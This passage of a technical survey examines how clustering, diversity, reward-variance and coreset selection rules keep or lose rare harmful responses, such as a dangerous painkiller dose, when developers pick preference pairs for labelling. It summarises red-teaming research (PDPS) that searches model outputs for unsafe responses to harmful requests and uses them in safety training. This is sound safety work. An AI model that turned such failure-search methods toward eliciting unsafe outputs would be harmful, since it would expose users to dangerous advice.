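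A similar rule maximises the smallest distance between any two picks. *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (2020) explains that algorithms for this rule also use farthest-first. In the example, four ordinary picks score the same as three ordinary picks and a harmful one, because the smallest distance is 2 in both sets. Farthest-first would pick the harmful response, but an exact solver might not.

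Another option is to maximise the sum of the distances between all pairs of picks. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, use a version of this rule to search for unsafe responses. The best totals in the example are:

| Harmful picks | Ordinary picks | Summed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 36 |
| 2 | 2 | 42 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 |
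| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The rule picks two nearly identical harmful responses and leaves out two ordinary groups that make up half the pool. With a budget of eight, it would pick all four harmful responses. *DisC Diversity* found the same tendencies to pick outlying points and duplicates. In *The Most Dispersed Subset of Random Points in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, Cunden, Cuppone and colleagues (2026) worked out the extreme case for a large number of points scattered evenly in all directions around a centre. Using squared distances, they found that the best subset consists of exactly the points outside a certain ball. Such a subset may suit a search for unusual failures, but it is a poor sample of typical preferences.

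The next table shows how large or how distant the harmful group would have to be for each rule to keep it, with everything else in the example unchanged.

| Rule | Size needed at distance 10 | Distance needed for a group of four |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 190, for an even chance | no distance is enough |
| K-medoids | 50 | more than 124.5 |
| K-means (best clustering) | 6 | more than 11.2 |
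| K-centre (farthest-first) | 1 | more than 2 |
| Summed distance | 1 | more than 2 |

### Selecting by reward

A developer can also select responses by an existing reward model's scores instead of their embeddings. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, studied this for reinforcement learning, where generating responses takes fewer computing resources than training on them. Their preferred rule, max-variance down-sampling, keeps the set of *m* responses whose rewards have the largest variance.

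Xu and colleagues proved that some combination of the highest and lowest rewards always maximises the variance. If a selection includes a response with a below-average reward but leaves out one with an even lower reward, swapping them moves a reward farther from the average, so the variance can't fall. The same holds above the average, and repeating the swaps leaves only the highest and lowest rewards. To find the best selection, the developer sorts the rewards and tries each split between top and bottom. This is the summed-distance rule in one dimension, because the variance of a set of numbers is proportional to the sum of their squared pairwise differences.

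Suppose the reward model scores the four ordinary groups 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If it scores the dangerous responses 0.1, max-variance selection picks two of them and two responses scored 0.9. If it scores them 0.6, perhaps because they are polite and clear, the rule picks none. If it scores them 0.95, the rule picks two of them as the best responses in the pool. Picking them in this last case is useful if a person then labels them, because the labels would correct a serious error in the reward model. Xu and colleagues' method trains directly on the rewards without this labelling step, so it would make the dangerous advice more likely.

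The tests of max-variance selection used only mathematics and chemistry problems with checkable answers, where a fluent wrong answer doesn't earn the marks for correctness. On these problems, it beat random selection and two other rules. One rule takes only the responses with the highest rewards, so it would select the dangerous responses only when the reward model overrated them. The other takes responses at evenly spaced reward percentiles. With a budget of four, these are the 12.5th, 37.5th, 62.5th and 87.5th percentiles, so this rule would always miss a group in the bottom 0.4%.

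Developers use a similar rule to build preference pairs, taking the best and worst response to each prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) explains that this helps because a model learns little from a strong chosen response if the rejected one is almost as strong. Finding the true best and worst requires scoring every candidate, so the paper proposes methods that predict which two responses are likely to differ most and have only those two annotated. Both approaches leave a harmful response with a middling score out of the training data.

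### The price of coverage

Real pools also contain garbled responses. If the example includes three of them, each at a distance of 12 from every other response, including each other, farthest-first selection starting from an ordinary response takes all three, because 12 is more than 10, and has no place left for the harmful group. The labeller then uses three of the four comparisons to confirm that a readable answer is better than gibberish. An exact k-centre solution also has to take all three, because omitting one would leave it at a distance of 12 from the nearest selected response. Selection by summed distance takes them too.

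K-medoids handles junk better. Given a fifth place, it would choose a harmful response, which saves 40, over a garbled one, which saves 12.

*A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports this problem on real images. Farthest-first selection first picked an overexposed sunset and cars and birds half hidden behind bushes. When the dataset included corrupted images, it picked noisy and blurred ones. Classifiers trained on small selections did badly. Sener and Savarese's good results with k-centre don't necessarily conflict with this, because they started from a random set of labelled images and then added large batches, so a few odd images would have been a small share of the total. The danger is greatest when few items are selected, such as when a developer picks a handful of responses per prompt.

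One remedy is to let the rule ignore a fixed number of responses, *z*, when it measures the largest distance. With *z* = 3 in the example, every best selection includes a harmful response, and the largest remaining distance is 2. *OverclusterDRG* (Bhardwaj, Dabas and Gupta, 2026) gives a fast way to find good selections under this rule. The method runs farthest-first for *k* + *z* steps, so that outliers can't fill all the places, and then chooses the best *k* of these candidates. Results were much worse with fewer than *z* spare candidates and changed little with more than *z*. In the example, the method would keep a harmful response, but its tie-breaking rule would also keep two garbled ones.

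Choosing *z* is difficult. With *z* = 7, the rule can ignore the four harmful responses along with the three garbled ones, and the best selection is one response from each ordinary group. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested allowances of 10% and 20% of the data, either of which is far more than enough to ignore a harmful group making up 0.4% of the pool. Sener and Savarese allowed one outlier in 10,000, which means none in a pool of about 1,000. No value of *z* is safe in general, because distance alone can't distinguish a dangerous answer from a garbled one.

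It's probably better to remove garbled text before selection. Hajra and colleagues combine distance with the average probability the model gives each token, which penalises gibberish more than fluent answers. A developer can also set a fixed distance and let the number of labels vary, as *DisC Diversity* proposes. Its rule requires every response to be within that distance of a pick, and no two picks to be that close to each other. With a distance of 3, the example needs five labels, one for an ordinary response, one for a harmful response and one for each of the three garbled responses.

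### When a small group survives

The k-medoids calculation can be written as a general condition. Suppose the budget is one place short, as in the example. Let *n* be the number of responses in a group, *w* the weight of each, and *d* their distance from the nearest pick if the group gets none of its own. Leaving the group out adds *nwd* to the cost, and k-medoids leaves out whichever group adds least. The harmful group, marked *h*, therefore survives if

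$$n_h \, w_h \, d_h > \min_{g} \; n_g \, w_g \, d_g$$

where *g* runs over the ordinary groups. In the example this is 4 × *w* × 10 > 249 × 1 × 2, which gives the weight of 12.45.

Weiss proved a similar result for k-means. If a cluster's centre is the average of its members, removing it raises the total squared error by at most the cluster's size times the squared distance to the nearest other centre. For the harmful group this bound is 4 × 100 = 400, close to the exact increase of 394. Raising the distance to higher powers makes size and weight matter less, until only distance matters, as in k-centre.

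The condition assumes that ordinary groups have no spread. In a real pool they do, and a second pick in a large group can reduce the total distance more than a first pick in a small one, so a larger budget doesn't guarantee that the small group is represented. Suppose the developer can select a fifth response, and a second pick in one ordinary group would bring its 249 members closer to a pick by 0.2 on average. That would reduce the total distance by about 50, compared with 40 for a harmful pick, so k-medoids would still leave out the harmful group.

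Generating more harmful responses raises *n*. If an altered model had supplied 50 of them instead of four, k-medoids would keep the group without any extra weight. But the developer should not use importance weights as *w* at this stage, because they restore the original proportions, in which the harm is rare. If each of the 50 had an importance weight of 1/2,000, together they would count as 0.025 of a response, and k-medoids would drop them.

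### When harmful responses look ordinary

The example favours the harmful group by placing it five times as far from the ordinary groups as they are from one another. Many embeddings have a fixed length of 1, which limits how far apart two responses can be. At a cosine similarity of *s*, the distance is √(2 − 2*s*). Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between answers to the same question usually exceeds 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 gives a distance of 0.63, while an unrelated text, with a similarity of zero, is 1.41 away, or 2.2 times as far. At that ratio, the harmful group would need 112 members to survive k-medoids and 28 to survive k-means.

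A harmful answer to the same question may be much closer than that. Suppose the dangerous responses differ from one of the ordinary groups only by an extra zero in the dose, and the embedding places them 0.1 away from it. Leaving them out now adds only 0.4 to the k-medoids total distance, so they would need a weight of more than 1,245 to be selected. K-centre also drops them, because 0.1 is less than 2. If the distance is zero, no weight is large enough. The selection then treats them as covered by the response picked from the combined group, which has a 4 in 253 chance of being harmful.

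How often this happens probably depends on the kind of harm. Hajra and colleagues plotted 1,024 responses from Llama-2-13B-Chat to each of three dangerous requests, and the unsafe responses mostly lay apart from the safe ones, with some overlap. But most of the safe responses were refusals, which look very different from instructions. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared the internal representations of chosen and rejected responses, which are often both attempts to answer. The two sets had clearly different averages but mostly overlapped. A rejected response isn't necessarily harmful, so this is only indirect evidence that subtly harmful responses are hard to separate from safe ones.

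Weiss's results also suggest that a developer shouldn't assume a rare harm will form a distant group. On three standard collections of embeddings, none of them of responses to a prompt, the added distance test saved no clusters, because every small cluster that the size rule removed was close to another one. The clusters that the test did save came mainly from tables of network traffic, sensor readings and locations.

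If a safety classifier can recognise the harm, the developer can add its score to the embedding as an extra coordinate, scaled so that flagged responses lie far from unflagged ones. In the example, a gap of 10 would be enough for k-centre to keep the responses with the extra zero. The added coordinate would not help k-centre keep a harmful response that the classifier fails to flag.

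## What a coreset guarantee says about rare responses

A developer who selects responses by k-medoids knows that the summed distance is small, but not how closely the loss on the selection matches the loss on the whole pool. Coresets are designed to limit the difference between the two losses, and the strictest kind protects rare responses.

### The guarantee

Suppose each response in the pool belongs to one pair, and let ℓ_θ(*i*) be the loss of reward model θ on pair *i*. The total loss on the pool, *L*(θ), is the sum over all pairs. The developer chooses a subset *S* and gives each chosen pair a weight *w_i*, roughly the number of pairs it stands for. Following Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2017), in *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning*, the subset is an ε-coreset if

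$$\left|\sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\ell_\theta(i) - L(\theta)\right| \le \varepsilon\, L(\theta)$$

With ε = 0.05, the weighted loss on the subset is within 5% of the full loss. A strong coreset meets this bound for every model in a class, such as every setting of the reward model's parameters. Weaker coresets meet it for only one model, such as the current one or the one with the lowest loss on the full pool.

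The difference matters a great deal for rare harms. For example, a pool of 1,000 pairs might contain 996 ordinary pairs and four that compare a safe answer with one that recommends a dangerous dose. The table shows three possible reward models. A loss of 6 means the model scores the dangerous answer about 6 points above the safe one.

| Reward model | Loss per ordinary pair | Loss per harmful pair | Total loss | Share from harmful pairs |
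|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 522 | 4.6% |
| B | 0.01 | 6 | 34 | 71% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.4% |

Suppose the developer labels a single ordinary pair and gives it a weight of 996. For model A the weighted loss is 498, which is 4.6% too low and so within the 5% limit. For model B it is 9.96, which is 71% too low, because model B has learned the ordinary preferences almost perfectly but still ranks the dangerous dose higher. Model C gets everything right, yet its weighted loss is also 9.96, so training on this subset doesn't favour C over B.

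A strong 5% coreset for a class that includes model B must therefore contain at least one harmful pair. A guarantee that covers only model A allows the developer to drop all four harmful pairs. That guarantee can also stop holding during training. If the loss on the harmful pairs stays at 6, they make up more than 5% of the total loss once the loss on ordinary pairs falls below 0.46.

Bachem and colleagues show why the strong form is useful for training. If ε is below one third, the model that does best on the coreset has a total loss on the full data of at most 1 + 3ε times the lowest possible. The proof needs the guarantee to hold for only two models, the best on the coreset and the best on the full data. The developer knows neither in advance, so the usual solution is a guarantee that covers every model in the class.

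### Sampling by sensitivity

Random sampling is a poor way to build a strong coreset. No random sample of 100 of the 1,000 pairs gives an estimate close to model B's true loss. A sample has a 66% chance of containing no harmful pair, in which case the estimate is 71% too low. If it contains one, that pair counts as ten, and the estimate is 106% too high.

Sensitivity sampling corrects this by drawing the pairs that could matter most more often. The sensitivity of a pair is the largest share of the total loss that it makes up under any model in the class:

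$$s_i = \sup_\theta \frac{\ell_\theta(i)}{L(\theta)}$$

The developer adds up the sensitivities to get the total, *T*, then draws *m* pairs with repeats allowed, choosing pair *i* with probability *s_i*/*T* on each draw. Each drawn pair gets a weight of *T*/(*m s_i*), so pairs with a high sensitivity are drawn more often but get a smaller weight each time. For every model, the weighted loss equals the full loss on average.

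If the class consists of models A, B and C, a harmful pair has a sensitivity of 0.177, from model B, and an ordinary pair has 0.001, from model C. The sensitivities sum to 1.70, so the four harmful pairs receive 42% of the draws instead of 0.4%. Four draws would include at least one harmful pair 88% of the time. With 100 draws, about 42 would fall on the four harmful pairs and 58 on ordinary pairs. Each harmful draw would have a weight of about 0.1, and each ordinary draw a weight of 17. The developer needs to label a repeated pair only once.

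The sampled pairs are importance-weighted, so the harmful ones still count as about four in 1,000 during training. Sensitivity sampling makes them likely to be labelled but doesn't give them extra influence.

One hundred draws aren't enough for a 5% guarantee, since the typical error is between 6% and 8%, depending on the model. Keeping all three errors below 5% in 95% of repetitions takes about 1,070 draws, which is more than the size of the pool. Sampling is more useful for larger pools. A pool of a million pairs in the same proportions has the same total sensitivity, so about 1,070 draws would still be enough.

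Sensitivity sampling also limits how much depends on any one draw. *Fault Tolerant Coresets* (Prabhu, Schwiegelshohn and Shyam, 2026) proves that no drawn item can supply more than *T*/*m* of the full loss, or 1.7% with 100 draws here. Prabhu and colleagues use this bound to repair a coreset with corrupted entries by repeatedly deleting the entry with the highest sensitivity. That is reasonable once the weights have evened out the sensitivities, but a developer who cleaned the original, unweighted pool this way would delete the four harmful pairs first.

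The loss in the definition can come from something other than a reward model. In Bachem and colleagues' main example, k-means, each possible set of cluster centres is treated as a model, and the loss is the squared distance to the nearest centre. In the painkiller pool, with four ordinary groups of 249 and a harmful group of four, some choice of four centres covers every group except the harmful one. The harmful group then accounts for all of the loss, so each of its members has a sensitivity of 1/4, compared with 1/249 for an ordinary response. Sampling by sensitivity gives each group a one-in-five chance at each draw, so four draws include a harmful response 59% of the time, whereas k-medoids never selects one. Unlike k-medoids, a strong coreset must also preserve the loss for bad choices of centres.

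### Preferences as logistic regression

The best-developed coreset theory for preference labels covers a simple kind of reward model. Suppose the reward is linear, so that *r* = θ · φ, where φ is a list of *d* features of a response and θ is a list of *d* adjustable numbers. This is the case when a developer freezes a language model and trains only a final layer on top. The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair becomes

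$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\theta \cdot z}\right), \qquad z = \varphi_{\text{chosen}} - \varphi_{\text{rejected}}$$

This is the loss of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting one of two outcomes, applied to the feature differences *z*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes reward model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences. The theorems below apply only to the linear case. They don't cover training the whole language model, because that changes the features.

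A developer can't simply reuse k-means sensitivities for this loss. In *On Coresets for Logistic Regression*, Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues (2018) note that a point can have a high sensitivity for k-means and a low one for logistic regression. In their experiments, k-means-based sampling sometimes beat random sampling with small samples, but the two performed similarly with large ones.

### Why some pools can't be compressed

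Munteanu and colleagues also proved that no method can build small coresets for every logistic regression dataset, even with only two features. In their proof, each dataset has positively labelled points in some of *n* slots along an arc of a circle. They then add one negatively labelled point just inside one slot. If that slot is empty, a straight line can separate the negative point from all the positive ones, and the lowest possible loss is close to zero. Otherwise, no line can separate them, and the loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69.

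A summary that gives the loss to within any constant factor must distinguish these two cases for every slot, so it has to record which slots are full, which takes *n* bits. Storing one point takes roughly log *n* bits, so the coreset needs on the order of *n*/log *n* points, which is nearly the whole dataset. Every point on the arc could be the only one that some model gets wrong, so every sensitivity is close to 1 and no point is safe to drop. A pool with many unrelated rare harms, each represented by one pair, would have the same problem.

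Real datasets are usually easier, and Munteanu and colleagues introduced a number, μ, to measure how much easier. For a given θ, each pair has a margin θ · *z*, which is positive if the model ranks the pair correctly and negative if it doesn't. μ is the largest value, over all θ, of the total size of the negative margins divided by the total of the positive ones. Reversing the sign of θ swaps the positive and negative margins, so μ is also the largest ratio of positive to negative. It is infinite if some model ranks every pair correctly.

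Munteanu and colleagues estimated μ at 1.9 for a forest-type dataset, 4.4 for a web-spam dataset and 35 for a network-intrusion dataset. In *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss*, Dexter, Drineas and Khanna (2024) later showed that linear programming can compute μ exactly and that earlier approximations could be far off.

A low μ doesn't make random sampling safe. Munteanu and colleagues describe a dataset of 100,002 points with μ = 1, in which two extreme points balance all the others and the best slope is zero. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 2% chance of including at least one of the extreme points. Without them, one slope direction classifies everything in the sample perfectly, so training keeps making the slope steeper, and the loss on the two missing points grows without limit. Sensitivity sampling would very likely include both.

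Later work cut the size of coreset needed for a given μ. *Coresets for Classification* (2021) reduced it to about *d*μ²/ε² points, and Woodruff and Yasuda (2022), in *Online Lewis Weight Sampling*, matched this with a method that reads the data only once. They also proved that the size of coresets that can be merged must depend on μ to some extent. Munteanu and Omlor (2024), in *Optimal bounds for $\ell_p$ sensitivity sampling via $\ell_2$ augmentation*, then removed one factor of μ. Dexter and colleagues proved lower bounds that apply to any form of compression. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and its last column uses 20 features, μ = 5, ε = 0.1 and a pool of a million pairs.

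| Result | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Munteanu and colleagues, basic method | √*n* μ*d*^1.5/ε² | 45 million |
| *Coresets for Classification* | *d*μ²/ε² | 50,000 |
| Munteanu and Omlor | *d*μ/ε² | 10,000 |
| Dexter and colleagues, lower limit when μ is a small constant | *d*/ε² | 2,000 |

The original theorem gives a sample size larger than the pool, but in practice the method works with much smaller samples. Munteanu and colleagues drew samples of about 1,400 to 31,000 from the network data, which has 494,021 connections. The method's error in the final loss never exceeded 22% and quickly fell below 4% as the samples grew, while the errors of random sampling and the k-means method stayed above 15%.

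The theorems are still hard to use for preference labels. A reward layer on a language model may have 4,000 input features, so *d*/ε² is 400,000 pairs at ε = 0.1, before any factor for μ. A linear model with that many features can also usually rank any 4,000 pairs perfectly, which makes μ infinite.

A clear-cut rare harm can make μ infinite by itself. Suppose one feature is non-zero only in the four harmful pairs, and labellers prefer the safe answer in all four. A reward model that uses only this feature never ranks a pair wrongly, however noisy the other 996 labels are, so μ is infinite and the theorems give no coreset size. A small coreset may still exist. In the earlier example, one ordinary pair with a weight of 996 and one harmful pair with a weight of 4 match the total loss exactly for all three models. But a developer can build this coreset only if they already know which pairs are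 harmful.

Even a perfect coreset preserves only the loss on the pool. Dexter, Khanna and colleagues (2023) note in *Feature space sketching for logistic regression* that this loss has no known connection to how well a logistic regression model does on new data.

### Choosing before the labels exist

Most coreset theory was written for people who have all the data and want to save computation. A developer who selects pairs for labelling doesn't yet know each pair's loss, because it depends on which response the labeller prefers.

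This is a limited obstacle for linear rewards, because swapping the preferred response only reverses the sign of *z*. The sampling probabilities used by Munteanu and Omlor rest mainly on leverage scores, which measure how unusual a feature difference is and don't change when its sign does. A developer can therefore calculate these scores for every pair before labelling any, but can't calculate μ and so doesn't know how many pairs to draw. Labels matter more for some other losses. According to *Subdata Selection for Measurement-Constrained Linear Regression under Model Misspecification* (2026), the strongest coreset guarantees for least-squares regression come from methods that use the outcomes to choose the subset.

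Leverage scores identify only harms that are unusual in the features. If the features barely distinguish a dangerous dose from a safe one, *z* is close to zero and so is the leverage score. Every linear reward model with weights of reasonable size then has a loss of about 0.69 on the pair, so the coreset guarantee can hold even if the coreset omits the pair. A model with better features might be able to learn the difference, but it would have no label for the omitted pair.

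Another option is to use the current reward model's scores. Before a pair is labelled, the developer can calculate its loss for either outcome and sample in proportion to the larger one. The sampling theorems allow this because they accept any upper bound on the sensitivities, though it takes more draws. It works badly for model B, because a confident model's larger possible loss is high whether the model is right or wrong. Model B scores the two answers in an ordinary pair 4.6 points apart. If the labeller disagreed with the model, the loss on that pair would be 4.6, not far below the 6 of a harmful pair. The harmful group would get 0.5% of the draws, although it makes up 71% of the true loss.

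*Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2024) shows that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose one item in a dataset has a loss of 1, all the others have a loss of 0, and nothing else distinguishes it. Nobody can find it reliably without checking the loss of a large part of the dataset. In preference labelling, checking an item's loss means paying to have it labelled.

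To get round this, Axiotis and colleagues assume that similar embeddings have similar losses. They cluster the data, measure the loss at each cluster's centre, and sample each item with probability proportional to that loss plus a term for the item's distance from the centre. About 1/ε² sampled items are enough for a guarantee on the current model's loss, with an extra error that grows with the spread of the clusters. The assumption held reasonably well on a translation dataset, where an example's loss was on average much closer to the loss at its cluster's centre than to a random example's loss. Gupta and colleagues make a related assumption, that clusters are tight, in a theorem about AMPO.

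A sample can meet such a guarantee even if it omits a few exceptions. Suppose the four harmful pairs lie 0.1 away from a cluster of ordinary pairs, and the current model is A. Axiotis and colleagues' theorem can allow for the sudden jump in loss from 0.5 to 6, and at ε = 0.05 the permitted error is about 28. Leaving out all four harmful pairs causes an error of 24, so a sample without them still meets the guarantee. Axiotis and colleagues say they aim to select "typical" items.

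### A guarantee for each group

Even a strong coreset limits only the error in the total loss. For model A, a 5% limit allows an error of 26, but the harmful pairs contribute only 24. The weighted loss on the harmful pairs could be zero, or double its true value, without breaking the guarantee.

The same slack affects training. Suppose disagreement between labellers keeps the loss on each ordinary pair at 0.5, however good the model is. A model that ranks the four harmful pairs correctly then has a total loss of about 498. A model that ranks them wrongly by 6 points has a total loss of 522, which is 4.8% higher. Bachem and colleagues' bound at ε = 0.05 allows the trained model's loss to be up to 15% higher than the best model's, so it doesn't rule out the model that ranks the harmful pairs wrongly.

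A developer could choose a smaller ε, but limiting the permitted error to 5% of the harmful group's loss would require an ε of about 0.23%. Because coreset sizes grow with 1/ε², this would take about 470 times as many labels. Even then, an error in the harmful group could cancel against an opposite error in the ordinary pairs.

A much smaller sample is enough if the developer divides the pool into parts, called strata, and builds a separate coreset for each. Gorantla, Gowda and colleagues (2022), in *Socially Fair Center-based and Linear Subspace Clustering*, used this approach to cluster data about people from different social groups while keeping the highest average loss of any group as low as possible. If the loss on each group's coreset is within a factor of 1 ± ε of that group's true loss, the highest of these losses is also preserved within 1 ± ε. The combined size of the coresets is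 at most the number of groups times the size of one coreset. The same argument works for a reward model's loss, provided that each stratum's coreset meets the guarantee by itself.

The number of strata can grow quickly if responses belong to several groups at once. *Coresets for Clustering with Fairness Constraints* (2019) builds a separate coreset for each combination of memberships that occurs in the data. Three safety flags give up to eight combinations, and ten give up to 1,024.

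Each stratum also needs enough labels. The logistic regression bounds apply to a stratum with its own value of μ, which is infinite if labellers always prefer the safe answer and some linear reward model can reproduce all their choices. The simplest solution for a small stratum is to label every response in it. In the earlier pool of 100,000 responses, of which a safety classifier flags 100, labelling all 100 with a weight of 1 preserves that stratum's loss exactly for every model, linear or not. The developer can then use the rest of the labelling budget on a coreset of the other 99,900.

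The developer must be able to identify the strata before labelling. A harmful response that the classifier misses ends up among the other 99,900, and the guarantee covers only that group's total loss.

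## What experiments on selection have found

The most direct way to test a selection rule would be to count the harmful responses in a pool before and after selection. The closest experiments measure slightly different things, such as how good a model becomes after training on the selection, or how often the selection includes at least one unsafe response.

### Taking the worst response from each cluster

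Gupta and colleagues tested AMPO, a selection method designed partly to address rare failures, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and an existing reward model scored them. In the AMPO-Coreset version, k-means divided the responses into clusters, and the lowest-rated response in each cluster became a negative example. Training then made the highest-rated response more likely relative to these negatives.

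A simpler version, AMPO-BottomK, takes the lowest-rated responses regardless of cluster, so the responses it selects may all make the same mistake. Gupta and colleagues argue that taking one negative per cluster lowers the risk of ignoring "minority clusters", which may be infrequent but very harmful. They expect this to help most when the reward model is noisy or the language model has rare but severe failures.

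Their results compare these two versions with a third, which uses weighted k-medoids, and with training on only the best and worst response.

| Selection | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.4% | 26.9% | 7.93 |
| Best and worst response only | 47.6% | 34.6% | 7.51 |
| Lowest-rated responses | 50.8% | 35.3% | 8.11 |
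| Weighted k-medoids | 51.6% | 37.9% | 7.96 |
| Lowest-rated in each cluster | 52.4% | 39.4% | 8.12 |

Taking one response from each cluster scored higher on all three benchmarks, but some of the margins are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a lead of 1.6 percentage points is about 13 questions. The lead on Arena-Hard is more convincing, at 4.1 points, or about 20 of 500 problems. The comparison did not include randomly chosen negatives, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on clustering.

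All three benchmarks measure general quality. Gupta and colleagues report no safety benchmark, even in the appendices, so their experiments didn't test the claim about rare harmful clusters. The reward model also scored all 32 responses before selection, so the method saved training computation rather than labels.

In a pool of only 32 responses, clustering may be less of an obstacle than the pool's size, because a rare behaviour will seldom appear in it at all. Suppose one of the 32 does recommend a dangerous dose of the painkiller, and the other 31 fall into four ordinary groups, with the same distances as in the earlier example. If k-means has to form four clusters, putting the harmful response in with an ordinary group adds about 88 to the total squared distance, while merging two ordinary groups adds only about 15. The best clustering therefore gives the harmful response its own cluster,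 and AMPO selects it. That didn't happen in the pool of 1,000, where the ordinary groups were much larger.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, selecting one response per cluster leads to an expected reward within a factor of 1 ± ε of the best any selection of the same size could achieve. This guarantee holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of new sets of responses. If a harmful cluster appears in one set in 1,000 and δ is 0.01, the guarantee could fail for every set that contains that cluster.

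Even in the sets the guarantee covers, a rare failure barely affects the expected reward. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so a response with a probability of one in 10,000 can change the expected reward by at most 0.0001.

The theorem also assumes that the responses form tight clusters, that there are exactly as many clusters as negatives, and that removing one response makes similar ones less likely too. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption may be too strict in practice. The third is a problem for subtle harms. If an answer giving a safe dose and one giving a dangerous dose are very close together in the embedding, training against the dangerous answer should also suppress the safe one, unless the safe one is the top-rated response, which the theorem exempts.

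### Narrowing a large pool by diversity

Better evidence about unsafe responses comes from Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), a method Hajra and colleagues built to find them. The model begins 1,024 responses to a request. PDPS cuts these to 256, then 64, then 16, and the model extends the remaining responses between cuts. At each cut, PDPS searches for a set of responses that are far apart in the embedding and fairly probable under the model.

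PDPS doesn't use a safety classifier to choose. Hajra and colleagues considered adding one, but were concerned that the search would then miss any harms the classifier missed.

They tested four models on 100 harmful requests from each of four public benchmarks. The table shows how often the final set contained at least one unsafe response, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Diverse beam search is an older method that encourages different wording while the model writes.

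| Selection | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 45% | 70% |
| Diverse beam search | 43% | 61% |
| PDPS | 83% | 96% |

When the models instead wrote all 1,024 responses in full, at least one was unsafe for 96.5% of requests on average. PDPS therefore found an unsafe response for almost as many requests with only 64 responses to check, one sixteenth of the full pool.

The benefit was largest where unsafe responses were rarest. For Llama-2-7B on one benchmark, 16 random responses included an unsafe one for 9% of requests, compared with 77% for PDPS. If every request had the same rate of unsafe responses, 9% would mean that about six in 1,024 were unsafe, similar to the four in 1,000 of the painkiller example. But the rates vary a lot between requests, since even 1,024 full responses included an unsafe one for only 73% of them. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe responses much more often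 on another benchmark, where PDPS raised the share of requests with at least one unsafe response only from 82% to 89%.

PDPS requires more generation than random sampling. To produce 16 responses of 512 tokens each, PDPS generates about 94,000 tokens, compared with about 8,000 for random sampling. The same 94,000 tokens would produce about 184 random responses, but someone would then have to judge them all. PDPS is therefore most useful when labels cost much more than generation.

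Its results also depend on how often the model fails. On one benchmark, 1,024 full attempts by the larger Qwen3-32B produced at least one unsafe response for only 56% of requests. A set of 64 responses from PDPS included one for 43% of requests, and 64 random responses included one for 15%.

Hajra and colleagues then tested whether the more varied failures were better training data. They collected unsafe responses from sets of 64 responses and trained a model to prefer refusals. Before this training, 64 random responses from the model included an unsafe one for 75% of requests. Afterwards, this fell to 36% with unsafe examples from random sampling, 41% with examples from diverse beam search and 24% with examples from PDPS.

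They attribute the difference to PDPS covering more kinds of failure. This is plausible, because ranking the methods by their results gives the same order as ranking them by the variety of their examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine distance between unsafe responses was about 0.20 for diverse beam search, 0.28 for random sampling and 0.45 for PDPS. Diverse beam search produced less variety than random sampling because it changed the wording more than the meaning.

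But PDPS also found more unsafe responses per request than random sampling in nearly all the tests, so part of the improvement may come from having more unsafe examples. A comparison with equal numbers of them would separate the two explanations.

### When minority examples don't stand out

Work on ordinary classifiers is less encouraging about embeddings. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied eight image and two text datasets with known minority groups. In one of them, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each type appear against their usual background. A classifier can do well using only the background, but it will then fail on the minority, such as waterbirds shown on land.

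They ranked the training examples by several scores and checked whether minority examples came near the top. Two of the scores used embeddings: an example's distance from the centre of its nearest k-means cluster, and its distance from the average of its class.

The next table gives results for distance from the class average on three of the more realistic datasets. The measure is average precision, which is 100% if all minority examples come before the rest and roughly the minority's share of the data if the order is random.

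| Dataset | Random order | Distance from class average | Same, after fine-tuning the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars (misleading objects) | 5.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| MetaShift | 30.4% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| CivilComments | 38.2% | 37.3% | 45.8% |

The distances were almost no help in identifying which examples belonged to a minority, and fine-tuning the embedding on each dataset gave a clear improvement only on CivilComments. The distances were more informative on a simple dataset of coloured digits and, to a lesser extent, on Waterbirds.

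Dharmasiri and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a score that doesn't distinguish minority examples is unlikely to remove them systematically. In a random tenth of UrbanCars, the misleading object was 1.92 times as common in its usual class as in the data overall. Subsets chosen by distance from the nearest cluster centre had ratios between 1.92 and 1.93, whether they contained typical or unusual examples.

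However, a score like this is no better than random selection at finding rare harms, and random selection usually misses a very small group when few responses can be labelled.

Choosing typical examples, meaning those nearest a cluster centre, also tended to produce classifiers that did worse on minority groups. The next table shows each classifier's accuracy on the group it handled worst, after training on 40% of the data.

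| Dataset | Random | Typical examples | Equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 37.1% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 56.9% | 78.5% |
| UrbanCars (misleading objects) | 52.0% | 44.0% | 61.6% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 79.3% | 72.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9% | 78.9% | 71.1% |

Selecting typical examples gave lower worst-group accuracy than selecting random ones on eight of the ten datasets. Changes in group proportions can't fully explain this, since the proportions hardly changed on UrbanCars. The classifier may also need unusual members of each group, which this rule leaves out.

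Taking equal numbers from each group beat random selection on seven of the ten datasets, but it requires knowing which group every example belongs to.

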